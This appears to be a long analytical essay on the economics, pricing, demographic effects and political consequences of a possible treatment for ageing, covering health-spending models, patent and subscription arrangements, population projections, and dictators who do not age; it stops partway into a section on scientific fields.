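Roughly 10 million people died of AIDS between 1997 and the end of 2003, most of them in Africa. Better access to treatment could have saved millions of them, though not all, since many were already very ill and few clinics could have treated them. Hepatitis C still killed about 240,000 people in 2022, although a cure had existed for nine years. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccinating 40 percent of people in every country against Covid-19 by the end of 2021 would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths.

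Estimates for semaglutide are much less certain. Devex cites an estimate that universal access to drugs of its type could save 28 million lives over five years, equal to about 9 percent of all deaths worldwide. That seems too high, because semaglutide cut deaths by 19 percent in a large trial of overweight people with heart disease. For the estimate to hold, nearly half of the people who die each year would have to benefit as much as those patients did.

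The same delay could lead to far more deaths with a treatment for ageing, because almost everyone would need it. Suppose the treatment could prevent a tenth of deaths each year but took 15 years longer to reach the countries where half of all deaths occur. At today's death rates, about 46 million people who could have lived longer with the treatment would die in those countries during the wait.

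## Who would pay for longevity treatment, and who would own it

If a treatment for ageing worked, people would want it badly, and richer people would be willing to pay more for it. Its owner could therefore charge far more than it cost to make. Who paid, and how many people went without, would depend largely on who controlled the price.

### Why richer people spend more on health

Health rose from 5.2 percent of Americans' total spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, the economists Hall and Jones (2007) argue that this was a sensible response to growing richer. A third car adds little for a family that already has two, but an extra year of life brings another year of everything the family enjoys.

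In the simplest version of their model, a person's lifetime wellbeing is

U = x·u(c)

where x is life expectancy and u(c) is the satisfaction from a year in which the person consumes c. People divide their income between consumption and health spending h, which buys extra years. The best division satisfies

h/c = (% gain in x from 1% more h) / (% gain in u from 1% more c)

As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less and less to their well-being, so a year of life becomes worth more to them. In the central version of the model, doubling a person's consumption roughly quadruples the value of a year of life. Health's share of spending then rises, unless extra health spending also becomes less effective at lengthening life.

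Hall and Jones calculated that the best share of gross domestic product (GDP) for the United States to spend on health would exceed 30 percent by 2050 in most versions of their model, with a range of 23 to 45 percent. The actual share was 17.2 percent in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Spending Reached 17.2% of GDP as Coverage Models Differ* (2026). The model describes what the country should spend rather than what it will spend, so the lower figure does not refute it. Hall and Jones acknowledge that richer Americans do not spend a larger share of their incomes on health than poorer ones, which is harder to reconcile with the model. They suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting people's choices.

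The model also assumes that each extra year of life costs more than the last. Even with such high spending, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years in 2050. Dominic Coey (2026) argues that societies spend heavily on a problem only if they value the solution highly and the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Ageing has so far been too hard, but if AI made longer lives achievable "at considerable expense", Coey thinks health could take a large and growing share of income.

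Coey expects longevity treatment to be expensive because the biology, experiments and regulation are difficult. But these difficulties mainly raise the cost of developing a treatment, which the world has to pay only once. If the result were a pill as cheap to make as today's HIV drugs, health spending might even fall. Coey's prediction is much more plausible for a personalised cell therapy.

### What slower ageing is worth

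*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimated how much Americans would pay to age more slowly. It began with the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. The paper used that figure as the average for adults aged 25 to 65.

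They then divided this value among the years a person has left, taking account of health, consumption and leisure. They gave less weight to distant years and to years the person might not live to see. Finally, they calculated how much the total would rise if health declined more slowly and the risk of death grew more slowly.

One extra year of life expectancy gained in this way is worth about $334,000 to a 40-year-old and $379,000 to a 60-year-old, who would benefit sooner. If health declined as fast as before, the 40-year-old would value the extra year at no more than $232,000. The gains to everyone in the United States, including people not yet born, add up to $37.6 trillion for one extra year and $366.8 trillion for ten.

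These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. An earlier simulation by Dana Goldman and colleagues valued a gain of 2.2 years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues adjusted their own estimate to match that study's age group, discount rate and value of life, they still got $21 trillion. Goldman's team assumed that ageing would slow gradually rather than at once, which explains part of the remaining difference.

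The gain from ten extra years is about 17 times the country's GDP in 2019, but it is not money that a government could spend. Much of it is health and free time, which cannot pay a nurse's salary. A 40-year-old may value an extra year at $334,000 without having anywhere near that much money. Willingness to pay also depends on income. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, puts the benefit of one extra year at about 4 to 5 percent of GDP annually across a range of countries. That percentage is far fewer dollars in Malawi than in Switzerland, although people in both countries may want to live just as much.

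### The cost at three prices

About 3.1 billion people are over 40. The table compares the cost of treating all of them with the $10.6 trillion the world spent on health in 2023 (WHO, *From Surge to Slowdown*, 2025).

| Price per person per year | Total per year | Compared with world health spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $310 billion | 3% |
| $1,000 | $3.1 trillion | 29% |
| $50,000 | $155 trillion | about 15 times as much |

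At $50,000 a person, treating everyone would cost about one and a half times the world's GDP, so no tax or insurance scheme could pay for it. Only a minority could have the treatment until the price fell.

If treatment cost $1,000 per person, rich countries could probably afford it for everyone over 40. About half of their people are over 40, so the cost would be around $500 per inhabitant, or about a sixth of the $3,038 that high-income countries spend on health care per person on average (Picci 2026, *Health care spending is not evenly distributed*).

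Even a price of $100 would be too high for the poorest countries. About one in six of their people is over 40, so treating everyone over 40 would cost roughly $17 per inhabitant. The World Bank (2025) reports that governments and donors together spent an average of $17 per person on health in low-income countries in 2024, less than a third of what a basic package of services costs. Treating ageing would use up that whole budget, leaving nothing for services such as vaccination and midwifery.

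Foreign aid paid for 32 percent of health spending in those countries in 2023, before the recent cuts. The Gates Foundation is putting at least $1 billion into AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its head, Mark Suzman, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that greater efficiency from AI cannot replace the billions that governments have withdrawn.

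### Savings, longer careers and pensions

A treatment for ageing would also save money on other care. At $1,000 a year, it would pay for itself if it cut the world's other health spending by 29 percent. Most spending in rich countries goes on chronic disease, but slower ageing would postpone much of that disease rather than prevent it, which makes a cut that large harder to achieve.

Suppose a person's care costs $3,000 a year in good health and $20,000 a year in the last decade of life. Over 80 years, the average is $5,125 a year. If a longevity treatment extends life to 110 years and the last decade is just as expensive, the average falls to $4,545, a saving of $580 a year. The treatment itself, taken from age 40 at $1,000 a year, averages $636 a year over the whole life, so the savings would cover most of its cost.

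Longer careers could easily cover the rest. Someone who worked ten more years at $50,000 a year would earn an extra $500,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government would collect $150,000 of that, about twice the $70,000 cost of 70 years of treatment. But the insurer that buys the drug may not collect the tax, so it could refuse to pay for a treatment that would benefit the country as a whole.

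If people lived longer but retired at the same age, public pensions would become unaffordable, because most of them pay today's pensioners from taxes on today's workers. The table assumes a stable population in which everyone starts work at 25 and retires on half the average wage.

| Age at death | Tax on wages if people retire at 65 | Retirement age that keeps the tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 25% | 65 |
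| 95 | 38% | 72 |
| 150 | 106% | 108 |

If people lived to 150, the tax needed to fund pensions would exceed everything workers earned. People who saved for their own retirement would do better, because their savings would keep earning interest. At a return of 2 percent above inflation, saving 14 percent of wages for 40 years would pay for a 20-year retirement on half pay, and saving 34 percent would pay for an 85-year retirement. But returns might well fall if everyone saved that much.

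Even small gains in lifespan would strain public budgets. Goldman and colleagues found that the 2.2 extra years they modeled would greatly increase American spending on pensions and health care for the old, although raising the ages of eligibility could offset the increase. Raising those ages would be politically hard. More than a million people marched in France in 2023 against raising the pension age from 62 to 64.

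These calculations also assume that people still earn most of the world's income by working. If AI did most of the work, governments would have to fund pensions from profits instead of wages, and who owns AI companies would matter even more.

### Ways to reward the inventor

A company that invents a drug normally patents it. Courts in the United States and Britain have ruled that only a human can be named as the inventor on a patent, so a drug that AI designed with little human help might not be patentable. The company could still have a temporary monopoly if the drug is a biological medicine, because American regulators do not approve copies of a new one until 12 years after they approve the original.

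If a few AI companies came to invent most drugs, governments and donors would have several alternatives to letting them charge whatever they liked.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive patent | patients and insurers | the owner sets the price |
| Public purchase of the patent | taxpayers | the government and the owner agree a price, or an auction sets it |
| Advance market commitment | donors, usually with a contribution from poor countries | donors specify the product and the subsidy |
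| Fixed subscription fee | a health service or insurer | the buyer and the owner negotiate the fee |
| Health Impact Fund | governments | independent assessors measure the health gains |
| Windfall clause | the company's shareholders | the company sets the terms, and trustees distribute the money |

**Exclusive patents** would encourage companies to develop the treatment but could exclude most of the people who need it. For example, the treatment might cost $50 per person a year to make, with 1 billion people able to pay $2,000 a year and another 2.1 billion able to pay only $200. A company charging everyone the same price would make a profit of $1.95 trillion a year at $2,000 but only $465 billion at $200, so it would choose the higher price and leave two-thirds of the patients untreated. Charging poor countries less would help, as it did with HIV drugs. Competition would also help if AI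 made it easy for rivals to design a different molecule with the same effect.

In a **public purchase**, the government buys the patent and lets anyone make the drug. The economist Michael Kremer suggested in 1998 that an auction could reveal what the patent was worth. The government would usually buy it at a price based on the bids, but would sometimes let the highest bidder buy it, so that companies had a reason to bid honestly. This could fail for a drug against ageing because ten years of the profits in the example come to almost $20 trillion, and the only companies able to bid might be a handful of AI firms that could collude. The government could threaten a compulsory licence to get a lower price, but investors might then hesitate to fund the next drug.

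An **advance market commitment** is a promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist or is in short supply. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Donors have to specify in advance what counts as success, which is difficult when it could take decades to prove that a drug slows ageing. A commitment would work better after the drug had been proved, when the aim would be to get enough factories built.

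Under a **subscription**, the buyer pays a fixed fee for as much of the drug as it needs. Australia agreed in 2015 to pay about A$1 billion over five years for hepatitis C drugs, with no limit on the number of patients. Treating another patient then adds almost nothing to the drug bill, so the health service has a strong incentive to find more. Hepatitis C patients are cured within months, but people might need a drug against ageing for life, and its owner could demand far more at renewal once millions depended on it. A contract lasting until the patent expired would avoid this.

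The **Health Impact Fund**, proposed by the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis, would pay companies for improving health instead of for selling drugs. A company that joined would sell its drug at cost for ten years in return for a share of the fund proportional to the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the drug produced. But most of the benefit from slower ageing would come after those ten years. The fund would also be much too small to persuade any company to give up a patent worth trillions, since its supporters have suggested roughly $6 billion a year, or about $2 for each person over 40.

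A **windfall clause** is a company's advance promise to give away part of any extreme profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it for AI companies in 2020. In their example, a company gives away 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world GDP, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. With world GDP at $106 trillion, a company that made $1 trillion in profit in a year would give away only about $9 billion. One that made $2 trillion would give away about $198 billion, enough to buy the $100 treatment for nearly two-thirds of people over 40.

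A company that promised to share its profits would pay out only after earning them, perhaps by charging prices that excluded the poor. It might also abandon the promise before paying anything. OpenAI once capped its early investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with the rest going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, long before returns had reached it, and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

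If a drug were cheap to make, it would probably be most practical for rich countries to buy long subscriptions and for the company to give free licences to generic manufacturers in poor ones. Rich governments could fund the subscriptions from the extra tax people would pay over longer careers, and the company would lose little revenue from the free licences because poor countries could never have paid much. Middle-income countries would be the hardest to accommodate, as they were with the licences for hepatitis C and HIV drugs.

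### What AI companies had promised by late 2026

AI companies are already moving into drug development. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it would run its own programmes for overlooked diseases (WTOP News, *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool*, 2026). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) says these diseases include rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, and describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Choosing neglected diseases helps patients whom other companies ignore, but it does not determine what Anthropic would charge them. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) presents cures as part of the company's plan to make profits after its stock market listing.

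The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, says it wants everyone to benefit from better treatments and cures. Its most concrete step towards open access is more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere could use, announced in *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). One project will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep secret. This could reduce the cost of developing drugs, but it would not require anyone to sell them at a low price.

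Neither company is publicly known to have made a binding promise to cap its drug prices or license its drugs to generic manufacturers. The foundation could pay for some treatment. Its stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million that year, but it had started the year with $14 million on hand. If it spent 5 percent of the stake each year, it could buy the $100 treatment for about 84 million people. If it spent the whole stake at once, it could treat everyone over 40 for about six months.

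## Effects on population size and age structure

If everyone could have a treatment that stopped ageing, deaths would fall far below births and the world's population would grow. *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, an essay by the philosopher John K. Davis in Orbiter, cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of respondents worried about overpopulation. It also quotes Peter Singer's warning that there would "soon be more people than the world can support".

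The world has about 8.3 billion people, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026), and roughly 135 million births a year. Even if nobody died from tomorrow onwards, the population would take about 60 years to double if births continued at that rate. Growth after that would depend mainly on how many children people had.

### Why births matter more than deaths

Demographers measure childbearing with the *total fertility rate*, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population's size steady when death rates are as low as today's. If women have about 1.5 children each, every generation is roughly three-quarters the size of the one before.

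Imagine that nobody ever dies and that the founding generation has N people. If each generation is r times the size of the last, and r is below 1, the total approaches

N(1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = N/(1 − r)

If each generation is 0.75 times the size of the one before (r = 0.75), a founding generation of 1 billion has 750 million children, about 560 million grandchildren, and so on. The total approaches 4 billion but never exceeds it. At replacement fertility, r is 1, so each generation adds another billion and the total grows without limit. Above replacement, each generation adds more people than the last.

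Accidents and violence would lower these totals. The last column of the table uses an annual death rate of 0.07 percent, Bostrom's figure for people who stay biologically young. Generations are 30 years apart, and each total is a multiple of the founding generation's size.

| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Total after 300 years, no deaths | Final total, no deaths | Highest total, 0.07% die each year |
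|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.8 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | no limit | 48 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 43 | no limit | no limit |

At 1.5 children per woman, deaths overtake births after about 270 years and the population starts to shrink very slowly. At replacement fertility, even this low death rate eventually stops growth, but only once the population is 48 times the size of the founding generation.

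These multiples do not apply directly to today's 8.3 billion people, because several generations are already alive. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, calculated that if world fertility settles at 1.8 children per woman or below, at most about 26 billion more children will ever be born. If none of those children and nobody alive now died, the population would level off at around 34 billion after several centuries.

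All these totals assume that women have children only at the usual ages. A treatment that also restored fertility could change the result completely, because someone who lived for 1,400 years would have time for many more children. If women had just one child per century, births would outnumber deaths by seven to one and the population would double about every 160 years. The population would stay level only if women had one child every 700 years.

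Postponing children slows population growth if people don't have more of them in total. With 60 years between generations instead of 30, a population with 1.5 children per woman would still approach four times the size of its founding generation, but it would take twice as long.

### Sweden without ageing

In *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* (2010), the demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected Sweden's population under several anti-aging treatment scenarios. They started with the 2005 population of 9.1 million and held the birth rate at that year's level, about 1.8 children per woman. Without treatment, the population would fall by a third within a century. The life-extension advocate More lists the results in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*.

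| Scenario | Change by 2105 |
|---|---|
| A tenth of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% |
| A tenth at first, then 1 percent more each year until only 5 percent refuse | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| Everyone grows younger from 40, until their risk of death is that of a 10-year-old | +47% |

The 22 percent rise is small partly because a 60-year-old's risk of death is still fairly high. If it stayed at that level for life, half of men would die by 134 and half of women by 180. More gives the same 22 percent for a scenario in which people grow younger from 60. That looks too low, since far fewer of them would die than if their risk stopped rising.

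In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, they explained that fertility below two children per woman limits how large a population can grow. They chose Sweden as their example because its records are accurate, and they would not guess a figure for the world without a separate study.

### A worldwide rollout

In *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) attempted a global forecast using International Futures, a computer model that links population to the economy, energy and food. The Pardee Institute, which runs the model, did the project for the SENS Foundation, a charity that de Grey helped to found. Not all of the results were good publicity for the foundation.

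The model assumed that the whole world would adopt the treatment over 20 years, starting in 2020. It also assumed that the treatment would nearly eliminate death and illness from disease and let people have children at any age. According to *A World Without Aging*, a video script from the advocacy group Lifespan.io, the model assumed far fewer fatal accidents as well.

Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* quotes a paper that models the world's population with and without a treatment for aging. If fertility falls slowly to 1.9 children per woman, the model projects 14.8 billion people in 2100 with the treatment and 10.1 billion without it. With the treatment, the population reaches 11.6 billion if fertility falls to one child per woman, and almost 20 billion if it rises to three. Income per person is 30 percent higher with the treatment than without it.

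Hunger was the worst result. Without the treatment, the undernourished share of the population fell from 13 percent in 2010 to 4 percent in 2100, but with it the share fell only to 10 percent. Because the population was also larger, that meant about 1.5 billion hungry people instead of 400 million. In the model, the treatment raised food production by roughly a quarter but the population by almost half. The forecast assumed no major new farming technology, which seems too pessimistic if scientists have just ended ageing.

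*A World Without Aging* forecasts that energy use would grow eightfold between 2010 and 2100 with the treatment, compared with fivefold without it. Carbon dioxide in the air would pass 600 parts per million, or 800 if countries burned more coal. Unless countries turned to coal, carbon dioxide levels would be only slightly higher than in the forecast without the treatment, so most of the warming would not be due to longer lives.

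Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, expect even less effect on the climate. They consider a treatment that adds 20 healthy years and that everyone takes by 2050. It would not change the population much before 2070 or 2080, by which time they expect the world to be close to carbon neutral.

The treatment's price largely determined whether the rollout was possible. Hughes and colleagues judged that even the richest countries could not afford $10,000 per healthy year but could manage $5,000. Poor countries would struggle even if discounts covered 95 percent of the cost. At $5,000, treating everyone now over 40 would cost $15.5 trillion a year, about one and a half times what the world spends on all health care. In the model, savings on other care eventually exceeded the cost of treatment, which took a little over 20 years at the $5,000 price. That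 result depended partly on the assumption that the price would fall to $1,250 by 2100.

### Why the forecasts differ, and what has changed since

Gavrilov and Gavrilova found that Sweden's population would grow by 22 percent in a century, while Hughes and colleagues found that the world's would more than double from 7 billion. Most of the difference comes from how the two populations were projected to change without the treatment. Sweden's was projected to fall to about 6 million, and the treatment left it some 80 percent larger than that. The world's was projected to grow to 10.1 billion, and the treatment made it 47 percent larger. By that measure, the treatment had a bigger effect in Sweden, where the population was older and the forecast covered a longer period.

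The world also had higher fertility than Sweden and many more young people who had yet to have children. But Hughes and colleagues assumed that women could have children at any age and that very few people would die, and both assumptions increased their total.

Fertility has fallen since both studies. The world average is 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from an estimate of about 30 percent a decade earlier.

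The population may peak much sooner, at 9 billion in 2056, according to an August 2026 forecast by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They think world fertility may fall below the replacement level in 2026 for the first time, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They found fertility trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any. The United Nations has mostly had to revise its own forecasts downwards, which is a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

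The UN still expects 10.2 billion people in 2100, almost the same as Hughes and colleagues forecast without treatment. But their model starts treatment in 2020. If treatment started in 2036 instead, about a billion people would die during the delay at today's death rates, and most of them survive in the model. Their forecast of 14.8 billion with treatment is therefore probably too high, and if Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right about fertility, the total could be several billion lower.

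Sweden's fertility has fallen to about 1.4 children per woman. A rough calculation suggests that ending ageing at 60 would now do little more than keep its population at its present size for a century.

### Would longer lives prevent depopulation or delay it?

Fertility is below 2.1 births per woman in 131 of the 237 countries and areas that the UN tracks. These places hold 68 percent of the world's people, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026). Arab News' *UN says world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s* (2024) reports that the population has already peaked in 63 countries. Many governments now worry more about having too few people than too many, and longer lives could help with that.

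*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* argues that longer lives would probably reduce the burden of population, since the longest-lived societies, such as Japan and Italy, have very low birth rates. This inference is weak. Parents have fewer children when they can expect them all to survive, and when women have more education and better alternatives. A treatment that let an 80-year-old live to 120 would not give a young couple these reasons to have fewer children.

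The case that longer lives can offset population decline is strongest over a few decades. *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline* compared cutting each country's death rates to Japan's level with immediately raising its fertility to replacement. In at least 28 countries, lower death rates did more to limit population loss by 2050. Bulgaria, for example, would have 6.29 million people with Japan's death rates and 5.88 million with replacement fertility, compared with 5.45 million if neither changed. Ending the comparison in 2050 favours lower death rates, because the extra babies born under higher fertility would not yet have had many children of their own.

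Kuruc and Manley think a larger population would also make people richer, since more people produce more ideas and share the cost of things like roads. They cite estimates that a 1 percent larger population raises income per person by 0.3 to 0.7 percent in the long run. The gain from ideas would be smaller if AI did most of the inventing.

In one projection, 20 extra years of life would only postpone the population's decline, making the population about 25 percent larger and moving its peak from 2086 to around 2100. Spears and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period. If world fertility settled at 1.2, East Asia's current level, the population would fall to 1 billion by 2340 and then halve within another 40 years. A population shrinking that fast would lose a 25 percent gain in about 13 years. Raising life expectancy from 100 to 120 made little difference to their long-run projections.

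Ending ageing altogether would have a different effect. If people lived 1,400 years, a case Spears and colleagues did not test, even a population with very low fertility would take many centuries to shrink. That would give people ample time to start having more children. Spears and colleagues show that how soon fertility recovers could permanently affect population size. In their main scenario, each year that passes before fertility begins to return to replacement makes the eventual stable population about 0.7 percent smaller.

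### Many old people, frail or healthy

Low fertility and long lives would leave very few young people. In the example where nobody dies and each generation is three-quarters the size of the last, about 7 percent of people would be under 30 after 150 years, and 1.5 percent after 300. Today, about half of the world's people are under 31.

How well a long-lived society could look after itself would depend on the health of its older members. If equal numbers of people were alive at every age, and everyone lived to 80 and was frail for the last ten years, one person in eight would be frail. Adding 20 healthy years before the decline would lower that share to one in ten. Adding 20 years of frailty instead, as medicine might do if it kept people alive without slowing their ageing, would raise it to three in ten.

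Ordinary statistics can hide this difference because they count everyone over 65 as dependent. On that definition, Spears and colleagues project that a world with fertility of 1.2 would eventually have about 150 older people for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. They note that the ratio would be lower if better health let people work longer. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* relies on a related idea, that people become old when they have few years left to live rather than at a fixed age. By that measure, a healthy 90-year-old with 40 years left to live would not count as old.

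Kuruc and Manley estimate that 20 more healthy years of life would increase the workforce by 50 percent and the population by 25 percent. They conclude that output per person would rise by 25 percent, although dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives a rise of 20 percent. Both figures depend on people working past today's retirement age, which would also be necessary to keep pensions affordable.

### Should people who live longer have fewer children?

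In the Orbiter essay, Davis argues that governments should make people choose between life extension and having as many children as they like, a policy he calls Forced Choice. Anyone who took the treatment would have to accept a limit on how many children they had.

Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour projected that a billion people who lived to 150 on average and had 1.5 children per woman would triple in number within 125 years and then stay at 3 billion. Limiting growth to a third would mean that only every other woman could have a child.

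The estimate that the population would triple seems much too high. A population cannot remain stable if its members eventually die and have fewer than two children per couple. If the age at which everyone dies rose from 80 to 150, and births fell by a quarter each generation, a population of one billion would peak at roughly 1.6 billion after 70 years and then decline. Davis (2023), in *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, uses a revised formula and concludes that a life expectancy of 120 would not add many people at the fertility rates of rich countries, but that one of 1,000 could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility.

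Davis defends the policy with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows governments to restrict freedom in order to prevent harm to others. Overpopulation would harm people who could not afford the treatment or did not want it, as well as other living things. Davis also suggests that people who took the treatment would have consented to the limit, since they could have avoided it by choosing a normal lifespan.

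One objection is that people never agreed to face this choice and would be harmed by losing something they badly want. Davis replies that failing to get what one wants cannot count as harm, because otherwise a ban on drunk driving would harm people who like to drink and drive. He also thinks the right to medical help may extend only to a normal lifespan. Even if that is wrong, he says, the harm to would-be parents must be weighed against that of a worsening population crisis.

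The comparison of harms is Davis's best argument, but it justifies the policy only if a crisis is likely. His appeal to a normal lifespan is much weaker. He himself says that vaccines and eyeglasses are unnatural but good, and a hospital would not refuse a healthy 95-year-old antibiotics just because she had already lived longer than normal. The argument from consent also weakens as the treatment becomes routine. If everyone else lived for centuries, a woman who wanted three children would have to accept an early death to have them.

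Another objection is that governments are unlikely to succeed in limiting births, so developing life extension would probably be wrong. Davis (2023) rejects this conclusion, but enforcing a limit would be very difficult in practice. Officials would have to know who had taken the treatment and stop those people from having more children. Many people would also have all their children before they needed the treatment, so the government would have to decide whether to refuse it to a 50-year-old who already had four children.

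China's one-child policy is a discouraging precedent for population control. According to More, Chinese fertility had already fallen from six children per woman to fewer than three before the policy began. Spears and colleagues say that population control policies have often done considerable harm and achieved little.

More rejects withholding treatment to keep the population down, asking whether a doctor should refuse to cure a child of pneumonia because the child might later step on other people's toes. The philosopher John Harris also prefers limiting births to limiting lifespans if overpopulation becomes a problem, according to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*. Kuruc and Manley suggest a milder measure for a distant future in which ageing has ended and the population keeps growing. People who chose not to age could be required to offset the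 social and environmental costs of that growth.

With fertility as low as it is now, governments have no good reason to impose Forced Choice in advance. They would have decades to see whether people who stopped ageing kept having children later in life. They could not wait indefinitely, though, because a population in which hardly anyone died would shrink very slowly once it had grown too large.

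## Political power, wealth and generational turnover

If hardly anyone died of old age, the people who held power, money and senior jobs could keep them for centuries. In *Against immortality?*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) says he would gladly press a button that raised life expectancy by 10 or 50 percent, but would be much more hesitant about one that multiplied lifespans by 100. He fears that a dictator could rule forever and that powerful people would suppress new ideas. How serious these dangers are depends on how much change now comes from people dying, and on whether societies could replace their leaders and break up fortunes in other ways.

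### Rulers who do not age

In September 2025 a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Xi said people could soon live to 150, and Putin suggested that repeated organ transplants could bring "immortality", according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). Transplants are unlikely to achieve that, because ageing affects the whole body. Xi had been in power for 13 years and Putin for 25, and MyJoyOnline noted that neither had expressed any intention of stepping down.

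Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He argues that democratic institutions keep the average age of their leaders steady by replacing them regularly.

When an autocrat dies, however, the regime usually survives. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The table gives the results from their summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

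| | Leader died in office | Leader left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |
| Democracy followed, if the regime fell | 30% | 46% |

Together, these figures imply that only about 4 percent of rulers' deaths led to democracy within a year, compared with about 26 percent of other exits. The people around a dead ruler had chosen to support him, and they usually unite behind a successor to protect their own privileges. Regimes without a strong party or army were more fragile, but only 22 percent of them collapsed.

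The comparison suggests that waiting for a dictator to die is a poor way to achieve democracy. It does not prove that such deaths prevent reform, because coups and revolts happen where people are already discontented.

A regime can survive and still change its policies. China's Communist Party kept power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, yet annual economic growth rose from 1.7 percent under Mao to 5.9 percent afterwards. To find out whether such cases were coincidences, Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, compared growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents. The state of the economy did not determine when these leaders died, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably came from the change of leader.

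They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, or 2.1 points in an autocracy. The effect was strongest among autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature to restrain them. The researchers detected no effect in democracies.

However, the average change in growth after a death was almost exactly zero. Some countries lost a bad leader and others a good one, and neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall. So the deaths of old rulers do not reliably make countries richer, but they do limit how long any one ruler's mistakes can last. If a bad leader cut growth from 2 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the country would be 14 percent poorer than otherwise after ten years and 77 percent poorer after a century.

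The futurist Anders Sandberg estimates that if autocrats did not age, their average reign would lengthen by only about four years, from roughly 12 to 16. The estimate comes from a statistical model of how age affects a leader's chance of losing power, which he describes in an interview quoted in the comments on Cotton-Barratt's essay. Most dictators fall to ambitious people around them long before old age becomes a problem.

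That average probably includes a few very long reigns. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) explains that once a ruler with highly personal power has lasted 20 years, death becomes the most likely way for him to leave office. If one ruler in ten accounted for the whole four-year average gain, each of those rulers would stay another 40 years.

Cotton-Barratt worries about these rulers. He imagines that 2 percent of dictators might find a way to hold power for 1,000 years or more, too few to show up clearly in historical data. Their share would grow over time, because each time another dictator was replaced, the successor might stay permanently. If 2 percent of new dictators never left, the others lasted 16 years on average, and the number of dictatorships stayed the same, permanent rulers would control more than a fifth of dictatorships after 200 years and about 70 percent after 1,000.

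Sandberg proposes term limits, which already remove most successful democratic leaders after one or two terms. They are least useful against the rulers who cause the most concern. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Russia changed its constitution in 2020 to let Putin stay in office until 2036. Democracies could benefit more, because some of their powerful posts have no term limit. If the nine justices of the US Supreme Court each had a 0.07 percent risk of dying each year and never chose to retire, a seat would open about once every 160 years.

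### Scientists and their fields

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm to group papers by topic, identified 3,076 narrow fields where these scientists had worked, and compared those fields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

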